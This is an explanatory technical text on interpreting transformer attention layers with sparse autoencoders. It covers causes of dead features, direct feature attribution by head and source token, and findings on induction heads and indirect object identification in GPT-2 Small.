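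Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a different cause: dimensions whose average value is large compared with how much they vary. Before the SAE applies ReLU or TopK, a feature's response to a vector $x$ is the dot product of $x$ with the feature's encoder weights $w$. With $\mu$ for the average vector, this splits into

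$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term $w \cdot \mu$ is the same for every token. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with an initial weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets about 10 from it on every token and is always active, while a feature with an initial weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and is never active. Neither feature responds to the text, even before training starts.

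Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert s \rVert$, where $s$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Assuming roughly bell-shaped variation, they derive the share of features that ReLU silences at the start:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 when one checks 100,000 samples. The formula gives almost no dead features for $\gamma = 1$, about 20 per cent for $\gamma = 5$ and about 39 per cent for $\gamma = 15$. Competition under TopK adds more dead features. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead features was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, across 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models.

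Subtracting the average from the data before training reduces the number of dead features. The share of features dead at the start of training fell from 83 per cent to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3. Removing the supposed cause nearly eliminated the effect, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, but most of this evidence comes from models outside language. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model in their main comparison, which used one middle layer per model, so outliers may not explain the failures on Llama's attention outputs.

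The two explanations are compatible. Wang and colleagues subtract the average before computing effective rank, so their measure doesn't detect outliers of this kind, and $\gamma$ doesn't measure how the variation is distributed among directions. Simon and colleagues also found some layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, where features stayed dead after centering because the variation was concentrated in a few directions. Equalising the variation across directions fixed those cases.

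The success of active subspace initialisation does not show which explanation of dead features on attention outputs is correct. A dimension with a large average and little variation lies mostly outside the directions of greatest spread, so projecting features onto those directions would also remove most of the constant term $w \cdot \mu$. A cleaner test would be to subtract the average from Llama's attention outputs, keep the usual random initialisation and count the dead features. If most of them remained, the average could not be the main cause.

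## How is an attention feature traced to heads and source tokens?

An active feature in an attention dictionary indicates that the layer wrote something recognisable at a token, but not which heads wrote it or which earlier tokens they drew on. Kissane and colleagues developed several ways to trace these sources. Weight-based head attribution uses only the SAE's weights, while direct feature attribution (DFA) uses the model's activations on a particular text.

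To see how they work, take a layer with two heads and the text "Maria sings because". At "because", an SAE trained on the joined head outputs $z$ has an active feature labelled "a woman's name came earlier". Each head's output has two numbers here, compared with 64 in GPT-2 Small, so $z$ has four. The feature's decoder direction $d$, its encoder weights $w$ and the recorded outputs are as follows, with a bar between the two heads:

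$$d = (0.8,\ 0 \mid 0,\ 0.6), \qquad w = (1,\ 0 \mid 0,\ 1), \qquad z = (0.6,\ 0.5 \mid -1,\ 2.4)$$

The encoder bias is −0.5.

### Dividing the decoder direction by head

Each stretch of $z$ belongs to one head, so the matching stretch of $d$ does too. Weight-based head attribution cuts $d$ into these slices and compares their lengths:

$$\text{share of head } h = \frac{\lVert d^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d^{h'} \rVert}$$

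The slices in the example have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, so head 1 gets 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent, and head 2 gets 43 per cent. A real layer can have a much flatter distribution. For a feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small that activates on tokens following "Dave", the highest share is 18 per cent and four heads have more than 10 per cent. An even split among the 12 heads would give each about 8 per cent.

The calculation needs no text, so running it on a whole dictionary takes little compute. To study a head, Kissane and colleagues sorted the layer's features by that head's share and read the top ten. They warn that features for a head's most prominent role can fill this list, making a head with several roles look as if it had only one. The sorting also favours features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses behaviour that several heads produce together.

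Slice length is only a proxy for how strongly a head writes a feature, partly because it is measured before $W_O$ is applied. If $W_O$ halved the length of head 1's slice and left head 2's unchanged, the lengths reaching the residual stream would be 0.4 and 0.6. Head 2 would then have the larger share, 60 per cent.

### Dividing the activation by head

Before the threshold, the encoder's dot product with $z$ is a sum over coordinates, so its terms can be grouped by head:

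$$f^{\text{pre}} = w \cdot z + b_{\text{enc}} = \sum_h w^h \cdot z^h + b_{\text{enc}}$$

The term $w^h \cdot z^h$ is the DFA of head $h$. Here it is 0.6 for head 1 and 2.4 for head 2. Adding the bias lowers their sum of 3.0 to 2.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Head 2 contributes 80 per cent of the sum of 3.0, although head 1 has the larger share of the decoder direction.

Both results are correct. The decoder shares are the fixed proportions in which the SAE writes the feature into the two slices. DFA measures how much each head's output contributed to the encoder's sum on this text. With an activation of 2.5, the decoder writes 2.0 into head 1's slice and 1.5 into head 2's, but the corresponding values in $z$ are 0.6 and 2.4. Other active features, the decoder bias or the reconstruction error must account for the differences of −1.4 and 0.9.

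DFA by head still works for an SAE trained after $W_O$. The SAE has no separate decoder slices for the heads, but the attention output is a sum over heads, so each head's term is $w \cdot W_O^h z^h$. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applies this version to a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello.

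DFA measures each head's contribution relative to zero, which can be misleading if a head contributes a similar amount on every text. In the example, suppose that across ordinary text head 2's term averages 2.0 and head 1's averages −1.6. With the bias, the encoder's sum would average −0.1, just too low for the feature to be active. On "Maria sings because", head 1's term is 2.2 above its average, while head 2's is only 0.4 above. Head 1 would then explain most of why the feature is active on this text in particular, even though its DFA is smaller.

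Because of the threshold, a head's DFA share can also differ from the effect of removing that head. If two heads each contribute 1.0 and the bias is −1.5, the feature has an activation of 0.5. DFA assigns half of the total to each head, but removing either one would turn the feature off. In a TopK SAE, DFA can explain the size of a feature's response but not why the feature was in the top $k$.

DFA also depends on using the encoder weights instead of the decoder direction. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made the other choice for SAEs on the residual stream. They calculate a "head loading" for the link between a source feature in one layer and a target feature in the next:

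$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ts}\; \big(d_t \cdot W_O^h W_V^h d_s\big)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their decoder directions, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Kamath and colleagues treat the encoder in such graphs only as a tool for inferring activations. Replacing $w$ with $d$ in the example gives 0.48 for head 1 and 1.44 for head 2, a split of 25 to 75 per cent instead of 20 to 80. The difference between the two splits could be larger for a feature whose encoder and decoder directions differ more.

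### Dividing each head's term by source token

A head's output is the attention-weighted sum of value vectors, so its DFA splits again:

$$w^h \cdot z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(w^h \cdot v^h_j\big)$$

Each term depends on the attention weight on token $j$ and on how strongly the encoder responds to that token's value vector. For the text about Maria, the numbers might be:

| | "Maria" | "sings" | "because" | Total |
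|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Head 1, encoder response to value | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | |
| **Head 1, contribution** | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Head 2, attention weight | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Head 2, encoder response to value | 4 | 3 | −1 | |
| **Head 2, contribution** | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| **Both heads** | 3.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

The bottom row is the DFA by source position. "Maria" is the main source, which we could not have determined from the attention weights alone. Head 2 attends three times as much to "because" as to "sings", but "because" lowers the feature's activation and "sings" raises it.

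The total for "sings" is zero because the two heads' contributions cancel out. A display that shows only the totals would make it look as if the heads ignored the token, so it helps to keep the full table of heads and tokens. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sum over heads by replacing the attention layer with many sparse units. Each unit has one output direction and one attention pattern, so its activation needs to be split only by token.

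Percentages are also hard to interpret when positive and negative contributions cancel. Kissane and colleagues traced a layer 10 feature at the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contributions were 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend", 0.11 from "Dave" and −0.27 from the marker at the start of the text. All the positive contributions sum to 0.94 and all the negative ones to −0.38, for a net total of 0.56. The contribution from "is" is 93 per cent of the net total but only 55 per cent of the positive total. In the Maria example, "Maria" contributes 113 per cent of the net total. Reporting the signed amounts avoids having to choose a denominator.

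Dividing a head's term by source position treats the attention pattern as fixed. Suppose head 2 would have placed a weight of only 0.1 on "Maria" if the current word had not been "because". Then the contribution from "Maria" would have been 0.4 instead of 2.4. The word "because" would have added 2.0 to the feature's activation by changing the query, yet its own entry in the table is −0.4. DFA counts only the content that heads copy from a token, not the token's effect on where the heads attend.

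The information at a source position may also have come from another token. By layer 10, the vector at "is" may contain information that earlier attention layers copied from "Dave". Finding the origin therefore requires tracing that vector back through earlier layers.

### Recursive DFA

Kissane and colleagues extended the method to earlier layers with recursive DFA. It uses SAEs trained on the residual stream as well as on attention, and works backwards from an attention feature active at position $D$:

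1. Calculate DFA by source position and choose a position $S$, usually one with a large contribution.
2. Use a residual-stream SAE to write the vector at $S$ as a sum of features, a bias and an error.
3. Calculate how much each residual-stream feature contributed to the original attention feature.
4. Choose one of these features and divide its own activation among the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers.
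5. Use the SAE of an earlier attention layer to divide that layer's contribution among its features.
6. Choose one of those attention features, treat $S$ as the new $D$, and repeat.

For step 3, let $g_r$ and $e_r$ be the activation and decoder direction of residual-stream feature $r$. With its scale held fixed, the normalisation before attention is a matrix $N$ plus a constant. The contribution of feature $r$ through head $h$ is then

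$$A^h_{DS}\; g_r\; \big(w^h \cdot W_V^h N e_r\big)$$

Head $h$'s full contribution from position $S$ is the sum of these terms over all residual-stream features, plus the terms for the bias, the error and the normalisation constant.

For step 4, let $u_r$ be the encoder weights of feature $r$. Leaving out the encoder bias, and counting only layers before the stream SAE, gives

$$u_r \cdot x_S = u_r \cdot x_S^{\text{embed}} + u_r \cdot x_S^{\text{pos}} + \sum_{\ell} u_r \cdot \text{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell} u_r \cdot \text{MLP}_\ell$$

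Step 5 replaces an attention output with $W_O$ applied to its SAE's features, bias and error. Each earlier attention feature $m$ then contributes its activation times $u_r \cdot W_O d_m$. In Gemma 2 and 3, this step would also have to hold the normalisation after $W_O$ fixed.

An MLP SAE can divide an MLP output into features in the same way, but the MLP's nonlinearity prevents an exact division among its inputs, so recursive DFA stops at each MLP's contribution. In their Othello study, He and colleagues traced through the MLP with an approximate division that holds part of the activation function fixed, as Arora and colleagues also did. They also skipped the residual-stream SAEs and wrote each attention input directly as a sum of features from the embedding and from earlier attention and MLP outputs.

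In the "Dave" example, Kissane and colleagues first traced from the final token back to "is", which contributed 0.52. The largest contribution at "is" was the residual-stream SAE's reconstruction error (0.13), and the feature they followed contributed 0.06. The largest contribution to that feature's activation came from the layer 5 MLP (3.14), where tracing would have had to stop. They instead followed the second-largest contribution, from layer 2 attention (2.61), and found the feature that is active on tokens following "Dave". They concluded that the model routes information about "Dave" to the final token through "is".

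This shows that such a route exists, but it accounted for a small part of the total. The residual-stream feature on the route contributed only 0.06 of the net 0.56, and the layer 2 attention output was one of several sources for that feature. The direct contribution from the "Dave" position was larger, at 0.11. Other features at "is" may also carry information about the name, so these numbers don't measure how much "Dave" mattered overall. A researcher who follows one item at each step can find an understandable path that explains little of the activation. Multiplying the fractions along the path, and reporting how much was lost to errors and MLPs, would show how much the path explains.

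Kissane and colleagues released Circuit Explorer, a tool that performs these steps on any prompt for GPT-2 Small. More recent tools cover newer models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) takes a head and a pair of tokens and lists which features at the attended token contributed to which features in the head's output. The paper also reports that a head's behaviour on one task rarely matches its behaviour across ordinary text, so attributions from a single prompt are a poor basis for naming a head. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention and MLP units.

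### The cost of holding normalisation fixed

DFA by head and by source position can use the recorded $z$ and value vectors, so neither requires an assumption about normalisation. Recursive DFA requires one when it divides a value vector among features of the residual stream. GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on every entry.

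A simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length shows the problem. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. After normalisation, the parts have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. If the longer part were removed, normalisation would divide the shorter part by 3 instead of 5, and its length would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. The fixed-scale calculation correctly describes the recorded run but does not predict this change.

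Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for a related method, direct logit attribution, which divides a next-token score among heads. They compared its estimates with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. On 1,000 text sequences, the average discrepancy for GPT-2 Small was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). It was zero in a version they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, but 58 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, so removing LayerNorm, rather than the extra training, eliminated the discrepancy.

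The 49 per cent figure is for the final normalisation, so the discrepancy may be larger or smaller for the normalisation before an attention layer. Recursive DFA passes through one such normalisation each time it moves back through an attention layer, so a long path depends on several fixed scales. Baroni and colleagues released GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, and running recursive DFA on those would avoid the problem. They caution, however, that these models' internals are similar but not identical to those of the originals.

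### From accounting to causation

A large DFA term is one part of a sum that the encoder computed on one text. Some causal conclusions follow from the arithmetic alone. Setting head 2's output at "because" to zero would lower the encoder's sum by exactly 2.4, and head 1's output would not change because the heads in a layer run in parallel. Running this ablation and checking the feature would only confirm this known result. It would not show that the model's predictions change.

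An intervention on attention can give a different result from DFA. If a researcher prevents head 1 from attending to "Maria", the softmax redistributes that weight, doubling the weights on "sings" and "because" to 0.6 and 0.4. Head 1's contribution falls from 0.6 to −0.8, a drop of 1.4, which is more than the contribution of 1.0 listed for "Maria" in the table. Replacing the word itself could also change the vectors at "sings" and "because" and the attention patterns of both heads.

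Ablating a head and measuring how the model's predictions change tests whether the head matters for behaviour. Kissane and colleagues did this for head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, whose top features suggested two unrelated roles: copying digits from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. They built a dataset for each task and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Removing head 2 raised the loss most on both datasets. The test didn't use SAEs, so it provides independent evidence that the head contributes to both tasks, but it doesn't show that the effect passed through the features that suggested those roles.

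A narrower intervention is needed to test whether head 2 carries information about "Maria" to the feature, and whether this matters for predicting "she". One could run the model on "David sings because", record head 2's value vector at the name, and insert it at the name's position in the original run, keeping that layer's attention patterns fixed and letting later layers run normally. If the route matters, the probability of "she" should fall. To check whether the effect passes through the feature, one could repeat the intervention and add back the feature's lost activation multiplied by $W_O d$. If the probability then recovered, this would be evidence that it does.

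The original route may be important even if the effect is small, because later heads may compensate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues intervened on the attention of heads that copy a name from earlier in the text. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to stop the copying. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suggest that later heads had been compensating. Repeating the "Maria" test with later attention patterns frozen would show how much of the route's effect this compensation hid.

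## What have attention-output features revealed about attention layers?

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used attention features to study what attention layers do in GPT-2 Small and two other models. Some of their results describe only what the features respond to, while others are claims about particular heads, which they also tested without an SAE. These tests avoid the errors that can arise when an SAE misses part of a layer's output or learns misleading features.

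### Three families of features

Kissane and colleagues found induction, local context and high-level context features in every model they studied. Induction features are active when a text starts to repeat an earlier sequence, and they predict how it will continue. If "blackboard" has already appeared and the text reaches "black" again, an induction feature raises the probability of "board". Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features can stay active for almost a whole text, for example one about pets.

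They examined one feature from each family in the second layer of GELU-2L, the two-layer research model. The last column gives the share of variation in source contributions that comes from the listed source tokens when the feature is strongly active.

| Feature | Predictions it raises | Main source tokens | Share from those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "board" comes next by induction | "board" | Earlier "board" | Over 99.9% |
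| In a question starting with "Which" | Question marks | Earlier "Which" | Over 95% |
| In a text about pets | Words about pets | Earlier words such as "dog" and "pet" | Over 90% |

The shares are lower when weak activations are included, but they still exceed half. In each case, attention carries forward information from an earlier word. A single head does nearly all of this for the "board" feature, while several heads contribute to the "Which" feature.

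GPT-2 Small also has features for behaviours that earlier researchers had attributed to particular heads without using SAEs. Features that respond to repeated words draw heavily on head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, both counted from zero), a known duplicate-token head. Features that continue sequences such as "15, 16" draw on head 9.1, and features that predict a name from earlier in the text draw on heads 9.6 and 9.9. Head 10.7, known for lowering the probability of words that have already appeared, is the top contributor to features that do the same.

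This agreement independently supports the attributions. It is weaker evidence that the list of families is complete, because researchers more easily recognise behaviours they already know. One feature in layer 9 predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". This surprised Kissane and colleagues, who had expected an MLP to do it because it seems to require checking that the current words are "and a" and that a number came before them.

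### The "board" feature in detail

The "board" feature activates on the second occurrence of a token if "board" followed the first. To test this description, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule that detects the pattern in text and compared it with the feature's activations. The rule nearly always detected the pattern when the feature was strongly active, but often didn't when the feature was weakly active.

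Some of the false positives may be looser repetitions that the rule should have counted. Others may occur because the dictionary has 16,384 entries while the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAE may combine the features it has to represent those it lacks. Interference between features in superposition could also cause some of the weak activity.

They then looked for the opposite error, where the pattern is present but the feature is inactive. They found 68 cases in a million tokens and read all of them. The texts contained the pattern, but "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token.

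The 68 misses are hard to interpret without knowing how often the pattern occurred. If it occurred 100 times, the feature missed most cases, but if it occurred 10,000 times, it missed fewer than 1 per cent. Excusing the misses also changes the description being tested, from a feature that detects every repetition to one that is active when "board" is a plausible continuation of a repeated sequence. A simple text rule can't check for plausibility.

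Two further tests ruled out simpler descriptions of the feature. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, it was active only where "board" came next, so it did not respond to all induction. It also did not respond every time the model expected "board". On a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk", the model confidently predicted "board", but the feature was inactive. It became active when "chalkboard" also appeared earlier in the sentence.

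To test whether the feature affects predictions, Kissane and colleagues ablated it wherever it was active in 10 million tokens. Places where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82 per cent of the total increase in loss. Head 1.6 accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the feature's activation. This head was already known to be an induction head, so evidence from outside the SAE supports that part of the account. The ablation removes a direction that the SAE supplied, so it shows that this direction affects predictions but not that it is a separate unit in the model.

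The same dictionary contains many features like the "board" feature. In 586 features, about 5 per cent of all live features, at least 60 per cent of the decoder weight was in head 1.6. To check whether these were induction features, the researchers found the token whose score each feature raised most, then tested whether the feature stayed inactive before that token first appeared and became active when the preceding token returned. Of the 586 features, 450 passed in more than 60 per cent of cases, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little weight in head 1.6. If a model has such a feature for every token in its vocabulary, a complete attention dictionary would have to include tens of thousands of these induction features.

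### Do induction features occur only in attention?

Kissane and colleagues hypothesised that induction features are unique to attention because they knew of none in earlier SAEs for MLPs. But the MLP study they cite, by Bricken and colleagues, used a one-layer transformer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes induction as a circuit that combines two attention layers. At each token, an early head records the previous token, and a later head uses this record to find the continuation. A one-layer model can't form this circuit, so the lack of induction features in its MLP isn't evidence about whether MLPs in larger models have them.

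Ge and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from GPT-2 Small. They studied a text in which "WebM" appears twice and traced back from an attention feature that predicts "M" after the second "Web". The largest contribution, 35 per cent, came from a feature of the first MLP that identifies the token "M". Other MLP features identified "Web", and attention features indicated that "Web" was the previous token. This split between MLP and attention features fits the hypothesis. However, tracing backwards from an attention feature in layer 5 can't show what later MLPs do with it.

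An MLP reads only the vector at the current token, so it can't look up what followed an earlier occurrence of that token. But that vector includes what attention has already written, so an MLP could respond to an induction feature by writing its own feature, active on the same tokens. An MLP dictionary could therefore contain features that look like induction features, even though attention did the lookup. Running the test that identified the 450 induction features on the MLP dictionaries in Gemma Scope would show whether they contain such features.

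### A survey of all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues used the top-ten lists described earlier to survey every head in GPT-2 Small. One of them read the features' top examples and judged whether the head's ten features were related. Some heads had a clear theme. The top six features of head 0.1 were all variants of the word "of", and those of head 8.5 concerned constructions such as "either A or B".

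| Judgement of the ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The estimate that at least 90 per cent of heads have several roles comes from counting every head except the 14 in the first row. Allowing one or two exceptions lowers the share to 85 per cent.

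Kissane and colleagues call these 14 heads candidates because the survey can't prove that any of them has only one role. It covered only the top ten features for each head, out of at least 24,576 in each layer's dictionary, so features for another role could rank lower.

They consider the evidence that a head has several roles stronger than the evidence that it has only one, because a single unrelated feature is enough to contradict the claim of one role. They therefore describe their estimate as a lower bound, which holds only if the features belong to the head. A feature can be among a head's top ten even if other heads write most of it, and the SAE may have learned some features that don't correspond to anything in the model.

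The count also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 track the subject of the text and raise the probability of related words. The annotator gave the head several roles because some of the subjects were unrelated, but one could also count subject tracking as a single role.

The ablation described earlier supports the survey's result for head 10.2 by confirming, without the SAE, that the head contributes both to copying digits and to completing web addresses. Confirming the estimate for the whole model would require similar tests on a random sample of heads.

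The survey also found a broad pattern across layers. In layers 0 to 3, most of the top features concern single tokens, word pairs and other simple patterns. In layers 4 to 9, more of them concern grammatical constructions and concepts, such as phrases that give reasons. Layer 10 still has complex features, including some for counterfactual statements, but layer 11's features mostly concern grammatical adjustments and word pairs. These descriptions come from one person's reading of the same ten features per head, and no separate test confirmed the pattern.

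### Long and short matches

Researchers had long wondered why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues read the top ten features of each head and noticed that head 5.1's features were active mainly after longer repetitions.

Suppose a text contains "A B C". If "B" appears again later without "A" before it, only one token matches, but an induction head can still predict "C". If "A B" appears again, two tokens match, so "C" is a safer prediction. The features suggested that head 5.1 specialises in matches of two or more tokens, while head 5.5 mostly handles matches of one.

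All the tests of this idea used the model without an SAE. The researchers first generated random sequences with repetitions of different lengths and measured each head's induction score, the average attention it places on the token that followed the earlier match. For one-token matches, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 scored about 0.7. For longer matches, head 5.1's score rose sharply to above 0.7, while head 5.5's rose much less.

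They also took real texts with matches of at least two tokens and broke the longer match. In the example above, they would replace the earlier "A" with a random token, leaving only "B" to match. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 still averaged 0.43, so induction remained possible after the change.

Two more checks gave similar results. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token rose sharply with longer matches, while head 5.5's stayed fairly constant. In a random sample of ordinary text, when head 5.1 attended strongly to a token other than the start marker, it was mostly following a long match, whereas head 5.5 was mostly following a match of one token.

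This is one of the best-supported findings from attention SAEs, because only the idea came from the features, and the tests would still support it if the SAE turned out to be flawed. Researchers had already found long-match induction in 2023, in both induction heads of a two-layer model without MLPs. The 2024 study added the finding that two heads in the same layer can specialise in different match lengths. This explains why these two heads are not redundant, but not why larger models have so many induction heads.

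The "WebM" example from Ge and colleagues fits this account. The matching text before "M" includes "in" and "Web", so the match is at least two tokens long. Most of the contribution to the "M" feature came through head 5.1. This is only one text, but Ge and colleagues used SAEs they had trained themselves.

### Indirect object identification

The most detailed use of attention features is in studying indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete sentences such as "After John and Mary reached the park, John handed a ball to" with "Mary" instead of "John". Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. A difference of 3.3, about the average for GPT-2 Small, means the model gives the correct name 27 times the probability of the repeated one.

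In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues had worked out which heads perform this task. The table lists the main heads, following the diagram that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reproduce in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

| Type of head | Main heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came before |
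| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Also detect the repeat, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this information to the final token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |

The specialisation by match length could explain why head 5.5, but not 5.1, is one of the main induction heads here. In the example, the first "John" follows "After" and the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long.

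The 2022 study found that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on which name is repeated and some information about where it first appeared. It called the latter a positional signal but didn't determine whether it encoded the name's absolute position in the text, the distance between the two occurrences, or something else.

### Three features that pointed to "and"

Kissane and colleagues first checked whether their SAEs preserved enough information to study the task by replacing each attention layer's output, one layer at a time, with its reconstruction. The average logit difference stayed close to normal in layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the later layers, but the model's overall predictions changed considerably, so the increase was probably a sign of damage.

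The SAEs were therefore good enough for studying the induction heads, but not the S-inhibition heads or name movers. The researchers suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that any one of these rarely comes up in training. Layer 0's SAE failed despite having the highest loss recovered of all, so a high score on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that an SAE preserves what a particular task needs.

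They then ablated each layer 5 feature in turn at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Two mattered most when the repeated name had first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third when it had first appeared after "and", as in "Mary and John". On ordinary text, all three were active on repeated words whose earlier occurrence had been next to "and". This suggested that the positional signal indicates which side of "and" the name was on.

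Ge and colleagues found something similar with their own SAEs. When they swapped the first two names in a prompt, the same heads were involved but the features were completely different. In the "John and Mary" version, the second "John" activates an induction feature that raises the score of "and", which followed the first "John" but doesn't come next here. The signal therefore has a simple origin. It comes from the same kind of feature as the one for "board", which later heads can use to work out where the name was.

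### Testing the role of "and" without the SAE

To test the hypothesis, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, recorded the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted those outputs into runs on the original prompts. If the altered prompts contained the right signal, the model should still favour the correct name.

The researchers altered the prompts in two ways. In the first, they replaced all the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". For example, "John and Mary reached the park, John handed" might become "It was a nice day. Tom and Lucy reached the park, and later that afternoon Tom handed". In the second, they changed only "and" to "alongside".

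They scored each result relative to replacing the outputs with zeros. With $D$ for the average logit difference,

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{D_{\text{altered}} - D_{\text{zero}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{zero}}}$$

Changing all the names and positions preserved 93 per cent of the gap between the normal logit difference and the logit difference with zeros, while changing only "and" preserved 43 per cent. If the logit difference were normally 3 and fell to 1 with zeros, these results would correspond to differences of 2.86 and 1.86.

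The 93 per cent result rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal. It doesn't show by itself that "and" matters, because the altered prompts also kept the names in the same order, so the signal could have marked the first name. Changing "and" to "alongside" keeps that order too, so the large drop counts against this explanation.

It doesn't follow that only the exact word "and" matters. The researchers repeated the test with other replacements:

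| Replacement for "and" | Share of logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| A comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

Replacing "and" with "plus", which is close in meaning, did the least damage, so the signal may depend on a broader notion of two things joined together. The model may also normally use "and" to work out which name came first, in which case changing the word would disrupt a signal about order. The results show that these layers' outputs depend strongly on the connecting word, but not that the signal depends solely on the name's position relative to "and".

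The role of "and" is still a discovery that earlier analysis had missed. An induction head attends to whatever followed the earlier name, so its attention pattern would look much the same in either version of the prompt. The features distinguished the two versions, and the tests that confirmed the role of "and" didn't use those features.

### Comparison with supervised features

Because researchers know so much about IOI, they can also build features for it by hand and compare them with those an SAE finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this in the 2024 preprint of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). The feature for a value such as IO = Mary is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the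 average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Adding the overall average and the features for a prompt's three values gives an approximation of the activation. To change the correct name from Mary to Mike, one subtracts one feature and adds another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mike}}$$

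Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) over all prompts, (5, 1) when the name is Mary and (2, 4) when it is Mike. The features are then (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the edit changes an activation of (5.2, 0.9) to (2.2, 3.9). Small variations unrelated to the name remain.

Makelov and colleagues judged each edit by comparing it with a full replacement, in which they inserted the whole activation from a prompt that contained the new value. Edits with supervised features gave the same next-token prediction as the full replacement at least 80 per cent of the time. This figure excludes edits to the repeated name, where making no edit often gave the same prediction too.

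For an SAE, an algorithm edited the original activation by removing or adding a limited number of features, with the added ones taken from the replacement activation. It chose the features that brought the two activations closest together. The SAE therefore didn't need a single feature for each attribute, or even features that a person could interpret.

The SAEs did worse than the supervised features. Editing SAEs trained only on IOI prompts could change Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but required altering more features. With SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required altering 32 or more features, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs gave no better control of the model than SAEs trained on IOI prompts whose feature directions were random and fixed.

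This seems to conflict with the success of the "and" study, which also used SAEs trained on web text. But Makelov and colleagues trained theirs on the outputs, queries, keys and values of individual heads, while Kissane and colleagues used the joined outputs of whole layers. Makelov and colleagues also hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and they were trying to change a signal precisely, which requires most of it to be in a few features. Kissane and colleagues used features to suggest a hypothesis, and a feature that captures only part of a signal can be enough for that.

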